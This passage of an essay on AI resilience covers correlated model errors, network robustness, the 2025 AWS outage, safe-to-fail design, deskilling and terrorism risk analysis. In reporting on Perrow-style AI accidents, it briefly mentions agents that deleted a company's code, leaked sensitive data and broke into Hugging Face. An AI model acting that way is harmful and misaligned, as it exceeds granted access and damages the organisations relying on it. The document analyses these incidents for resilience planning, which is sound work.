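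The choice of models matters too, because the method infers difficulty from what the models get wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors hardly seemed correlated, because any question they all missed just looked hard. When other companies' models were added and answered some of those questions, the correlation reappeared. Jo and colleagues conclude that the second leaderboard shows some monoculture (reliance on systems that fail alike), with clusters that seem to follow the models' origins, but they reach no conclusion about Helm.

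The objection matters less to someone choosing a backup. Knight and Leveson pointed out in 1986 that a user is harmed when two programs fail together, whatever the reason. If both of a hospital's models miss the same heart attacks, the second model doesn't protect those patients, even if their cases were difficult. The reason does affect the remedy. Using a different supplier might avoid a shared flaw in training, but a case that is hard for every model calls for another kind of check, and a case that is also hard for people may need an extra blood test.

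A buyer would like to know in advance which models are likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou tried to predict this from how models write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. The saving is larger when the answers share more patterns. They then checked whether pairs with less in common gave the same wrong answer less often on ten separate benchmarks.

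They did, on all ten, even after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but the average rank correlation was only −0.216. In the most dissimilar fifth of pairs, beyond-chance agreement on wrong answers was still about half what it was in the most similar group. A firm might use the method to shortlist second models, but could not use it to certify that any pair is independent.

### What real diversity takes

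Training several models on the same data can leave them all with the same gap. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows this with a small group of qualified loan applicants whom the data happen to omit. If one applicant in 1,000 belongs to the group and the data contain 1,000 people, the chance that the data include nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Every lender that trains on those data may then reject the same good customers, and rerunning the training will not help. If five lenders each collect their own 1,000 records, which requires five times as much data in total, the chance that all five miss the group is about 0.7 per cent.

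Even well-chosen models can fail together when they rely on the same false information, as they did with the false commentary in the simulated market. If a bank runs three models on the same news feed, an error in that feed can affect all three. Diversity may therefore need to extend to the inputs and, for the most important functions, include a method that does not use AI.

A backup of a different kind can be useful even if it is less accurate. Suppose a hospital's triage model misses 2 per cent of serious cases. A second model also misses 2 per cent, including half of those the first one misses, so 1 per cent get past both. A nurse misses 5 per cent, but if she misses only a fifth of those the first model misses, 0.4 per cent get past her and the model. She is a better backup than the second model as long as she catches more than half of the first model's misses. This works only if the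 hospital treats a patient as urgent when either the model or the nurse raises the alarm, which also produces more false alarms.

The table compares four backups for the hospital's triage service.

| Backup | Supplier's outage | Update that underrates heart attacks | Failure of the hospital's network | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second account with the same supplier | Fails | Fails | Fails | A small fee |
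| Another company's model | Works, unless both companies rent the same data centre | May catch the error | Fails | A second contract and regular testing |
| Fixed scoring rule on a local computer | Works | Catches the error if the rule covers the symptoms | Works | Lower accuracy |
| Nurse with a printed chart | Works | Catches the error if she grades patients before seeing the service's answer | Works | Staff time, including practice |

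Human judgement may be less independent of AI than it appears, because models learn from what people write. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to err in much the same subject areas as the models do (a correlation of 0.87), but this is suggestive at most because it rests on only five subject areas. He found no sign that forecasters had since absorbed the models' errors, but his test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size he estimated. A nurse who reads the service's answer first is likely to be a much less independent check than a forecaster with a good record.

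Few organisations can afford a different kind of backup for everything. Knight and Leveson expected designers to protect only the most critical functions this way. For the hospital, this could mean that a nurse independently checks patients with chest pain or breathing trouble, but not those with sprained ankles.

Choosing a different model can also benefit others more than the chooser. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this problem in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021). As Cohen and colleagues summarize it, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would. Kim and colleagues cite research in which monoculture helps applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more to choose from. Backups are different, because they are useful when they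 still work after others have failed. If every hospital in a city buys the most accurate triage model, none can help the others when it goes wrong. A hospital that chose the second-best model would be the only one to lose accuracy, while its neighbours would share the benefit of having somewhere to send their patients.

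## How networks fail under random faults and under targeted attack

If every hospital in a city buys the same triage model, they all depend on one supplier, which may depend on one data centre. Network scientists treat hospitals, suppliers and data centres as nodes, and the connections between them as links. They study how many nodes can fail before the rest become disconnected from one another.

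A node's degree is its number of links, and a hub is a node with a very high degree. In a well-connected network, one large cluster contains a sizeable share of all the nodes, and a path of links connects any two nodes in it. Researchers call this cluster the giant connected component and say a network has broken when only small fragments remain. Resilience here means robustness, and the function the network must maintain is connection.

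### Random loss and the loss of hubs

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) built two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so nodes in both had four links on average. The first was a random graph, in which they placed links between random pairs of nodes, and most nodes had close to four. In the second, each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few hubs and many poorly connected nodes. Such a network is called scale-free, meaning that the share of nodes with k links falls in proportion to a power of k.

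They then removed nodes, either at random to imitate faults or starting with those that had the most links, to imitate an attack. They did the same to a map of the 6,209 separate networks that made up the Internet and to a sample of 325,729 web pages. As they removed nodes, they measured the average number of steps between two nodes and the size of the largest cluster.

| Network | Random removal | Removal of the best-connected nodes |
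|---|---|---|
| Scale-free model | Losing 5% leaves the average path unchanged | Losing 5% doubles the path; the network breaks at about 18% |
| Internet | Losing 2.5% leaves the path unchanged | Losing 2.5% more than triples the path; the network breaks at about 3% |
| Web pages | A large cluster survives high losses | The network breaks at about 7% |

Food webs behave similarly. According to *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, they break up after about 95 per cent of species disappear at random, but after only about 20 per cent if the best-connected species go first.

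### The point at which a network breaks

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived a formula for the breaking point under random loss. Let κ be the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree. This is the average degree of a node that one reaches by following a link, and it is higher than the plain average because more links lead to well-connected nodes. The large cluster holds together only if κ is above 2, so that a typical node in it has one link to arrive by and at least one to leave by. Removing a random fraction f of the nodes changes κ to κ(1 − f) + f, which reaches 2 when

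f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

In a random graph with mean degree 4, the mean squared degree is 4² + 4 = 20. So κ is 20/4 = 5, and the network breaks when it has lost 1 − 1/(κ − 1), or 75 per cent, of its nodes. The preprint by Albert and colleagues gives only 28 per cent for its random graph, which does not fit the theory. After a 28 per cent loss, the surviving nodes would still average 2.9 links, and about 93 per cent of them would be in one cluster.

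Hubs raise κ sharply because the formula squares the degrees. In a network of 100,000 nodes where 99 per cent have 2 links and 1 per cent have 202, the mean degree is again 4, but the mean squared degree is 412 and κ is 103. Breaking this network by random removal means removing 99 per cent of its nodes, because nearly all the removed nodes have only 2 links and the remaining hubs hold a cluster together.

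An attacker who targets the hubs needs to remove only 1 per cent of the nodes. The hubs hold just over half of all link ends, so removing them leaves the other nodes with about one link each on average. κ then drops to about 1.5, and the network breaks apart.

In a scale-free network whose power law has an exponent below 3, κ grows with the network, so the share of nodes that must be lost at random to break it approaches 100 per cent. Cohen, Erez and colleagues took the Internet's exponent to be about 2.5, which makes κ roughly the cube root of the number of nodes. If the Internet had a million nodes, κ would be about 100, and the network would break only after losing about 99 per cent of its nodes at random.

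A network with a high breaking point may still keep only a small cluster connected as it loses nodes. If the network with 202-link hubs loses half its nodes at random, only about 56 per cent of the survivors are still in the large cluster, compared with about 80 per cent in the random graph. At a loss of 90 per cent, the hub network has technically not broken, but only about one survivor in nine is still in the large cluster. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, by the same group, points out that the damage from an attack also starts before the breaking point.

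In a comment on that second paper, Dorogovtsev and Mendes wrote that the breaking point is very sensitive to the number of dead ends, meaning nodes with a single link. A firm with one AI supplier is a dead end, and if that supplier fails, robustness elsewhere in the network does not help the firm.

### The best-connected routers are not the Internet's core

*The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) argues that attackers could not shatter the Internet's physical network of routers, the machines that direct its traffic, by destroying a few hubs. The paper disputes the famous claim that this vulnerability is the Internet's "Achilles' heel".

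They compared two small model networks with the same set of node degrees. One had its hubs in the middle. The other imitated Abilene, an American academic network, whose central routers had few but very fast connections. Its high-degree routers were at the edge, where each collected traffic from many users with slow connections. Engineers build networks this way because a router can handle only so much traffic, so it can serve many slow connections or a few fast ones. The Abilene-like network carried over 100 times as much traffic as the hub network. Even after losing many of its most important routers, it carried more than the intact hub network. Removing one of its best-connected routers cut off some local users but had little other effect.

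A list of node degrees is therefore not enough to identify the essential nodes. In *Lessons from “A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet’s router-level topology”*, Alderson, Doyle and Willinger (2019) complain that the Achilles' heel claim still circulates widely. Their editorial was not peer reviewed, and all three had worked on the 2005 article, but their logical point holds because many processes besides a preference for popular nodes can produce a power law, and not all of them put the hubs in the centre.

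The rebuttal does not fully answer the original experiment, which mapped links between separately run networks, not between routers. However, *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* rewired three maps of the former kind and also found that node degrees alone did not determine how well the network withstood attack.

Others doubt that scale-free networks are common. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested nearly 1,000 networks and found that a log-normal distribution fitted the degrees of most of them at least as well as a power law. In their 2018 preprint, 4 per cent of the networks met the strictest test for being scale-free and 52 per cent met the weakest direct one. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) replies that the limited size of real networks can disguise a power law. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*,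 thinks better terminology would remove much of the controversy.

This dispute matters less for resilience than it may seem. The network with 202-link hubs has only two different degrees, so it is not scale-free by any definition, yet it survives random loss and collapses when its hubs are removed. However, the guarantee that a large enough network withstands almost any random loss does not carry over to this network.

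A more basic problem is that a network can stay connected and still fail to work. Matisziw, Grubesic and Guo (2012) note in *Robustness Elasticity in Complex Networks* that most analyses of network structure ignore how much traffic flows between nodes. Two offices may still have a path between them that is too congested to use. Doyle and colleagues add that the Internet copes well when a component disappears, because traffic goes round it, but badly when a component keeps running and misbehaves. Worms and hijacked machines do their damage through connections that look healthy on a map of the network's links.

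### Cascades between networks

Networks also depend on one another. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled two such networks in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, pairing every node in one with a node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main cluster of connected nodes in its own network. When some power stations fail, their computers stop. Other computers then lose contact with the main cluster and stop too, which shuts down their power stations, and so on.

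For two random graphs with mean degree d, a fraction 2.4554/d of the nodes must survive the initial loss to prevent collapse. With a mean degree of 4, this is about 61 per cent, so the pair collapses after a random loss of about 39 per cent, whereas a single network withstands a loss of 75 per cent. The pair also collapses suddenly. About 31 per cent of all nodes are still working just before the breaking point and almost none just after it, while a single network's main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing.

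Hubs are also less useful in this model, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. For a given mean degree, a pair of networks is more vulnerable to random faults when the degrees of the nodes within each network are more unequal, which is the opposite of what happens in a single network.

Weakening the dependence between two networks enough makes the collapse gradual again. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews simulations in which the collapse was abrupt when 80 per cent of the nodes in each network depended on the other, but gradual when only 10 per cent did. In practice, weakening the dependence could mean giving some of the computers their own emergency power.

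The standard illustration is Italy's September 2003 blackout. Havlin and colleagues show a simulated cascade on maps of the Italian grid and its communication network. The simulation assumes that each computer drew power from the nearest station. It shows how such a blackout could spread, but it is weak evidence of how the 2003 blackout spread.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

A better-documented cascade happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. It began in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) describes as the company's most popular region. AWS uses automated software to manage its DNS records, which translate a service's name into an address that computers can find. That software had a hidden race condition, a fault that appears only when automated processes happen to run in an unlucky order. When it occurred,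 other systems could no longer find DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the database errors lasted just under three hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:40 a.m., but the whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. From 5:30 a.m. until after 2 p.m., for instance, some of the systems that distribute incoming traffic among machines had connection errors. An estimate of the disruption's length based only on the first component's repair time would have been too low by a factor of about five.

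The outage reached companies with no obvious connection to one another. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected, and heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messenger Signal was down for hours. A firm that used Slack and kept Signal as a backup could have lost both.

This is direct evidence that many separate services depend on one cloud region, but it does not show how many AI services do. Market shares would not show that either. A market split equally among three AI companies looks competitive, but all three can fail at the same time if they run in the same region.

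The Virginia outage also shows that an accidental fault can strike a hub. Random removal seems mild because every node is equally likely to fail and most nodes are unimportant. But if large, complicated services are more prone to accidents than small ones, networks with hubs are less robust to ordinary faults than the theory predicts.

### A small AI supply network

Suppose 100 firms each use one of four AI model providers. Provider A has 40 customers, B has 30, C has 20 and D has 10. A and C run on cloud X, B on cloud Y and D on cloud Z. All three clouds use chips from the same manufacturer.

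The formula for the breaking point does not apply here because the links run one way. A firm needs its provider's cloud, but the cloud works without the firm. Counting the firms that lose their AI service is more useful. If one of the 108 nodes fails at random, about three firms lose service on average, because the node is usually just one of the firms. If an attacker disables cloud X, 60 firms lose service.

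An obvious improvement is for A to keep a working copy of its service on cloud Y. Suppose Y, which already serves B's 30 customers, has room for 50 in total.

| Event | Firms without service |
|---|---|
| Provider A fails | 40 |
| Cloud X fails, and A has no copy elsewhere | 60 |
| Cloud X fails, A moves to Y, and Y has been enlarged to take everyone | 20 |
| Cloud X fails, A moves to Y, and Y crashes under the load | 90 |
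| Cloud X fails, A moves to Y, and Y turns away whatever it has no room for | 40 |
| The chip manufacturer stops production | 0 at first |

A diagram of the links would show the backup working in all three cases with a copy on Y. But in the worst of the three, the backup extends the outage from 60 firms to 90, including B's customers, who had no connection with cloud X. Duplicating a hub therefore requires spare capacity as well as a second link, and the second cloud must be able to refuse traffic before it crashes. The copy protects only against the loss of a cloud, not against a faulty model.

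The harm from a stoppage at the chip manufacturer depends on how long it lasts. A month's stoppage might go unnoticed by all 100 firms, because chips that the clouds have already installed keep working. A stoppage of several years would be much worse, because the clouds could neither expand nor replace worn-out equipment. The diagram doesn't show how long a stoppage lasts, so the manufacturer looks like the most important node in both cases, since everything leads back to it.

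### Substitution and failures without links

Users can change the network during a failure. C's 20 customers might open accounts with D within the hour or go back to doing the work themselves, and the count of 20 would then overstate the harm. Switching can also spread problems to other providers. Claude and Grok had problems around the same time as ChatGPT on 3 September 2026, possibly because ChatGPT's users had moved to them all at once, though it may have been a coincidence.

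The count also gives every firm equal weight. D has the fewest customers, but if one of them is the city's ambulance service, D may deserve more protection than A. An attacker might also choose a target because attacking it would cause more harm, or because it is easy to break into, rather than for its number of links.

Some failures can happen without links between systems. The research on correlated errors found that models from unconnected companies can make the same mistake. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and uses it for fraud does not have to go through any node that a regulator could protect. Duplicating cloud services would not help with either problem.

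For outages, a map of dependencies is still a sensible first step, and most of the work is finding the links. A hospital usually knows who supplies its triage service, but it may have to ask that supplier which cloud the service runs on, whether a copy runs anywhere else, and how many other customers would move to the same place at the same time during an outage.

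## Fail-safe and safe-to-fail design

A hospital that has mapped its dependencies can see which services will stop if a cloud provider fails. Its engineers also have to decide what state each service should be in once it has stopped.

### Two meanings of fail-safe

In the strict engineering sense, a fail-safe device moves to a safe state when it breaks. The usual example is a train's air brake. Compressed air in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, so if the pipe breaks, the pressure drops and the brakes automatically come on and stop the train.

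This works because a stationary train is usually safe. Many systems have no such safe state. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a pump that adds chlorine to drinking water is dangerous whether it sticks at zero or at full power.

People also use "fail-safe" more loosely, for a system they expect never to fail. Ecologists objected to this looser sense. Clark, Jones and Holling (1979) argued in *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design* that surprises affect every complex system, so policy should aim for designs that are safe, or "soft", when they fail. The train brake is a design of this kind.

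They also worried about learning by trial and error. This works well in a system that always recovers, but near a threshold a routine measure can cause a regime shift. By then, years of apparent success may have left the managers too inflexible to respond in time.

Clark, Holling and Jones (1975), in *Towards a Structural View of Resilience*, used an imaginary food store to show what can keep a system going. The manager's first protection is the store's own resources, such as spare stock and staff who can do more than one job. The second is outside help. For example, if someone orders 100 cases of ripe avocados instead of one, the store cannot sell them all, but other stores in its network might. The third is to depend less on anything the store cannot control, by using several suppliers or installing a generator.

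The landscape planner Jack Ahern applied safe-to-fail design to cities in 2011. Flood defences illustrate how it differs from fail-safe design. A levee keeps the streets behind it dry until the river overtops or breaches it, and then they can flood deeply within hours. By then, people may have built more houses there because the levee made the land seem safe. A riverside park designed to flood may go under water every few years and close for a week while workers clear the mud, but the water it holds stays out of people's homes. A large enough flood will overwhelm the park too, and a crowded city may have no room for such a park.

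### Whether serious accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however many safety devices they contain. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that separate failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. For example, one fault starts a fire while another silences the alarm, and the staff cannot work out what is happening. These systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that processes run fast, operators cannot stop them or isolate the broken part, and there is no other way to do the job safely.

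Perrow considered universities complex but loosely coupled. If a university's timetable software fails, lecturers can swap rooms or wait a day. In a tightly coupled system, an extra alarm may not help much and can even add to the danger, as a safety part did when it came loose in the Fermi 1 reactor.

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran such systems with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. They found that crews on American aircraft carriers trained constantly and checked one another's work, and that the rules let even a junior sailor halt flight operations.

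This is evidence that good organisation can make accidents rare, but it does not refute Perrow. The researchers chose organisations with good records, which may partly reflect luck. Perrow's claim is also hard to test, because "inevitable" has no time limit. The carriers' methods depend on crews who know how their equipment behaves, whereas a supplier can change an AI model overnight.

### Jackson's normal AI accidents

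In his July 2026 paper for RAND, Jackson extends Perrow's argument to AI. He expects "normal AI accidents" because firms are adding fast, unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and closely connected. He therefore wants firms and countries to maximize the net benefit of AI, which is its benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

Jackson's evidence that things go wrong is mainly reported incidents, such as agents that deleted a company's code or leaked sensitive information. He also cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. This evidence shows that AI accidents happen and that many firms are poorly prepared, but not that accidents are inevitable in Perrow's sense. An agent with too much access can delete a company's code without a second failure, and tighter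 permissions might have prevented that. Jackson acknowledges in a note that AI accidents may depend less on two failures coinciding than the accidents Perrow described.

The rest of the argument relies on hypothetical scenarios. Jackson describes four futures, from a large net benefit to a large net cost. In an illustrative graph, a country that obtains advanced AI second eventually overtakes the first because its accident costs are 5 per cent lower.

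How much that 5 per cent matters depends on how large the costs are. Suppose each country gains 100 a year from AI, and the second starts five years after the first.

| First country's accident costs per year | First country's net benefit | Second country's net benefit | Years until the second overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 105 |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 16 |
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | 7 |

The small advantage is decisive only if accidents cancel nearly all the gains. Jackson says that the incidents so far have done relatively little harm and have mostly affected whoever caused them, although the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents affected a company that had not deployed them. His claim about national advantage therefore depends on accidents doing much more harm than they have so far. His advice to limit what agents can do doesn't depend on this, because one bad accident can justify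 it for a single firm.

### A water utility whose AI fails

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is making it safe. A model failure may cause an unnecessary fraud alert at a bank, but it may cut off the water supply at a water utility. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. AI also needs electricity and water, so a utility's pumps could depend on a data centre that depends on those same pumps. They recommend adding protections now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

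Suppose an AI system runs a utility's pumps and sets the chlorine dose. The normal dose is 1 milligram per litre and the legal limit is 4. After an update, the AI misreads a sensor and calls for a dose of 10. The table shows six measures that could limit the harm.

| Measure | What happens at the utility | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The AI controls only one of two treatment works, and operators can disconnect it without stopping the pumps | That works' customers are still at risk |
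| Rate limit | The dose cannot rise by more than 0.2 milligrams per litre each hour | It also delays an increase that is needed |
| Reversible actions | Treated water spends six hours in a tank, which operators can drain | Nobody can recall water that has left the tank |
| Graceful degradation | A simple controller takes over and holds the dose at 1 | A fixed dose is wrong for unusually dirty water |
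| Manual fallback | Operators set the dose and run the pumps by hand | It needs enough people who know how |
| Staged release | One works tries the update for two weeks before the other installs it | Two dry weeks may not reveal a fault that appears in heavy rain |

Several of these measures work better together. If operators test the water by hand every four hours, the rate limit keeps the dose below about 1.8 milligrams per litre until the first test. The dose would take 15 hours to reach the legal limit, which leaves time for at least three tests. Without the rate limit, the tank would still leave time for one test. In Perrow's terms, the tank loosens the coupling between the treatment works and the customers.

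The rate limit would be harmful if the river became contaminated and the water suddenly needed a dose of 3, because that increase would take 10 hours. Operators therefore need an override that the AI cannot use.

Graceful degradation needs a trigger. The IEEE Computer Society describes systems that switch from full automation to fixed rules or human control when the AI's confidence drops or its behaviour becomes uncertain. At this utility, the AI could be completely confident in a wrong reading, so the switch should also respond to a second chlorine meter that the AI does not use.

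Disconnecting the AI may be difficult if it runs in a data centre with many other customers. Jackson warns that the operator may struggle to tell whose system is misbehaving, and that emergency officials may not have clear authority to disconnect it. A switch at the utility's end would avoid both problems. The switch would have to leave the simple controller running, or disconnecting the AI would cut off the water supply.

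Staged release does not end the need for testing. Security Buzz's *AI Is Moving Into Operational Technology* points out that a model may behave safely on its first day and drift months later. The article also recommends recording which model was in use and when it changed, which would help the operators connect a rising dose with a recent update.

### Whether people can still take over

Suppose the AI runs 12 pumping stations and one operator can run two of them by hand, so the utility needs six operators when the AI fails. If only two are on duty but four more can arrive within an hour, the water in the tank will last until they do. If the utility has kept only two operators, eight stations will stand idle.

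Even if a utility has enough operators, they may have forgotten what to do. The best-known evidence of such forgetting comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths inside the bowel and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). With samples of this size, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

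The study was not a randomized trial, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have affected the results. Doctors might also have used AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate among the rest without any loss of skill. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but they could not rule out every other explanation.

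*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 per cent of examinations before AI and 30.0 per cent after its removal. For the six experienced doctors, the figure fell from 28.3 to 27.2 per cent.

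This result is less reassuring than it looks. The experienced doctors' results are statistically consistent with a drop to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies also used different measures, since not every polyp is an adenoma.

The two studies also differed in timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. The Polish study is probably the better guide to manual fallback in the first hours of an outage, when staff have been relying on AI until that moment. The Norwegian study is more relevant to a failure that lasts for months.

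In both studies, the doctors still handled the instrument and examined the bowel themselves, while the AI only pointed things out. A water operator who has watched AI run the pumps for five years will have had much less practice, so the loss of skill could be greater.

Operators also have to notice that they need to take over. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, experiments with human-AI teams found that experts often struggle to recognize and recover from AI mistakes. If a drill begins with an announcement that the AI has failed, operators get no practice at noticing the failure. The utility could sometimes feed the AI a false reading during an exercise and time how long operators take to notice, while controlling the real dose separately.

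Skills can also disappear because nobody new learns them. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that many American government systems still use but few people now learn. When 24 million workers lost their jobs early in the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment payments going. This worked, but those programmers will not always be available.

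RAND proposes a reserve of critical workers with paid training places, regular recertification and drills. It argues that markets alone are unlikely to preserve enough of these skills. A single utility may need only a modest amount of staff time for this. If 24 operators each spent four days a year running the works by hand, the total would be 96 working days, less than half of one full-time job. Four days is a guess, and the utility would have to test whether it was enough. Practice would also reveal problems that a written plan could miss, such as a valve that has seized after years without use.

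### When a single failure is too many

Safe-to-fail design requires failures to be small, observable in time, and reversible. The chlorine error meets these conditions if the operators catch it while the water is still in the tank. A contaminant that the utility does not test for would reach customers unnoticed, however good the tank and the drills were.

The ecologists who proposed safe-to-fail design recognized this limit. In 1979 Clark, Jones and Holling warned that society's experiments were becoming so large that it might not be able to withstand the errors. They cited Wolf Häfele, who had used the term "hypotheticality" for the resulting dilemma, in which nobody dares to run the trials that would show whether a policy is safe. Safe-to-fail design cannot solve this problem if even the first failure would be a catastrophe.

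One response is to give AI less freedom where mistakes are more serious. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues for "bounded autonomy" in infrastructure, with human oversight that depends on the complexity of the task, the risk and the severity of the consequences. The paper proposes a framework but does not test experimentally whether it prevents accidents. The utility could let the AI schedule the pumps alone but require an operator to approve any large change in the chlorine dose. It could also install a dosing pump too small to exceed the legal limit at normal flow, so that a confident mistake by the AI could not cause that overdose even if an inattentive operator approved it.

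Releasing an open-weight model is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, a single misuse might be intolerable. The developer should then prevent that misuse before release, for instance by filtering the training data, or keep the weights private if it cannot. Spare hospital beds would still be worth having in case prevention failed, but they would not make the release safe to try.

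## Natural hazards and intelligent adversaries

How many spare beds a region should keep, or how high it should build a flood wall, depends partly on how often it expects to need them. Planners for floods, storms and earthquakes have good methods for estimating this. The US Department of Homeland Security borrowed some of these methods for terrorism. Governments may want to use them for AI-enabled attacks too, but the methods work only if attackers behave enough like natural hazards.

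### Pricing a flood

A flood with a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year has a return period of 100 years, which is the average gap between floods of at least that size. Two such floods can still occur in successive years. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent.

Flood records are often too short to include rare floods. A 50-year record has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no 100-year flood, so hydrologists fit a curve to the floods they have measured and extend it to rarer ones. The estimate is rough, but it has a physical basis, since small and large floods on a river mostly come from the same kind of rain.

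Planners then estimate the loss from each flood. Suppose a town faces three kinds, which occur independently.

| Flood | Chance per year | Loss | Chance per year of a loss at least this large | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | $1 million | 12.2% | $0.1 million |
| Medium | 2% | $10 million | 2.5% | $0.2 million |
| Large | 0.5% | $60 million | 0.5% | $0.3 million |

Plotting the fourth column against the size of the loss gives a loss curve, which insurers use to decide how much money to hold in reserve. The last column adds up to an average loss of $600,000 a year. A wall that stops the small and medium floods would prevent half of this loss, so it is worth building if it costs less than $300,000 a year.

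A common shorthand for the same calculation is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

For the flood, threat is the chance that the river rises, vulnerability is the chance that the water gets past the wall, and consequence is the loss if it does. For terrorism, threat is the chance of an attack and vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds.

The method assumes that frequencies are roughly stable or change in ways that planners can model. Climate change makes old averages less reliable, but hydrologists can allow for it by running rainfall models at higher temperatures. The method also assumes that the hazard does not respond to defences by seeking out the weakest point. A flood wall may push river water onto the opposite bank, but engineers can calculate where it will go.

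### An attacker who reads the risk assessment

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticized the use of this formula for terrorism, partly because it ignores correlations among the three factors. Suppose a warehouse leaves its gate open one day in ten, and a thief, who can get in only when the gate is open, comes one day in ten. Multiplying the two averages gives a burglary on 1 per cent of days, which is right if the thief comes at random. If he watches the gate and comes only when it is open, he gets in on 10 per cent of days, although neither average has changed.

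Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that a risk estimate can also become wrong because an attacker knows it. For example, if analysts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker learns the ranking, he may avoid the top two because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they look too difficult. He then carries out the third, and the attacks the analysts thought most likely never happen.

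Keeping the ranking secret is only a partial solution, because attackers can do their own research. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding and attack B a 60 per cent chance, and a success would kill a million people. The defender can spend everything on one attack and reduce its deaths to 100,000, or divide the money and reduce the deaths from either attack to 200,000. In a conventional analysis, the attacker has no chance of choosing A, so the defender should spend everything on B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40 per cent chance that he will learn it won't and try A instead. Defending against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the money saves 576,000.

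Past success rates can mislead as well. The table shows an invented record from the same article.

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Less skilled | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

For both groups, B succeeds about twice as often as A. In the bottom row, A appears about four times as likely to succeed only because the skilled attackers have mostly chosen it so far. If a defender sees only that row and spends the budget on stopping A, the skilled attackers may switch to B and succeed more often than before.

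Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who had defended conventional methods. Ezell and colleagues replied that such toy examples did not prove that other methods would work on real terrorism. Brown and Cox responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. This is logically correct, but counterexamples do not show how often the formula fails in practice, though Brown and Cox also said that nobody had shown it to do better than random guessing.

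### Two sites and one budget

A small example shows how much the attacker's choice can matter. Two sites are worth 100 and 95, and an attack on either succeeds half the time. The defender can harden the first site, which cuts the success rate there to 20 per cent.

If a hazard is equally likely to strike either site, the expected loss before hardening is

½ × (0.5 × 100) + ½ × (0.5 × 95) = 48.75

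and afterwards it is

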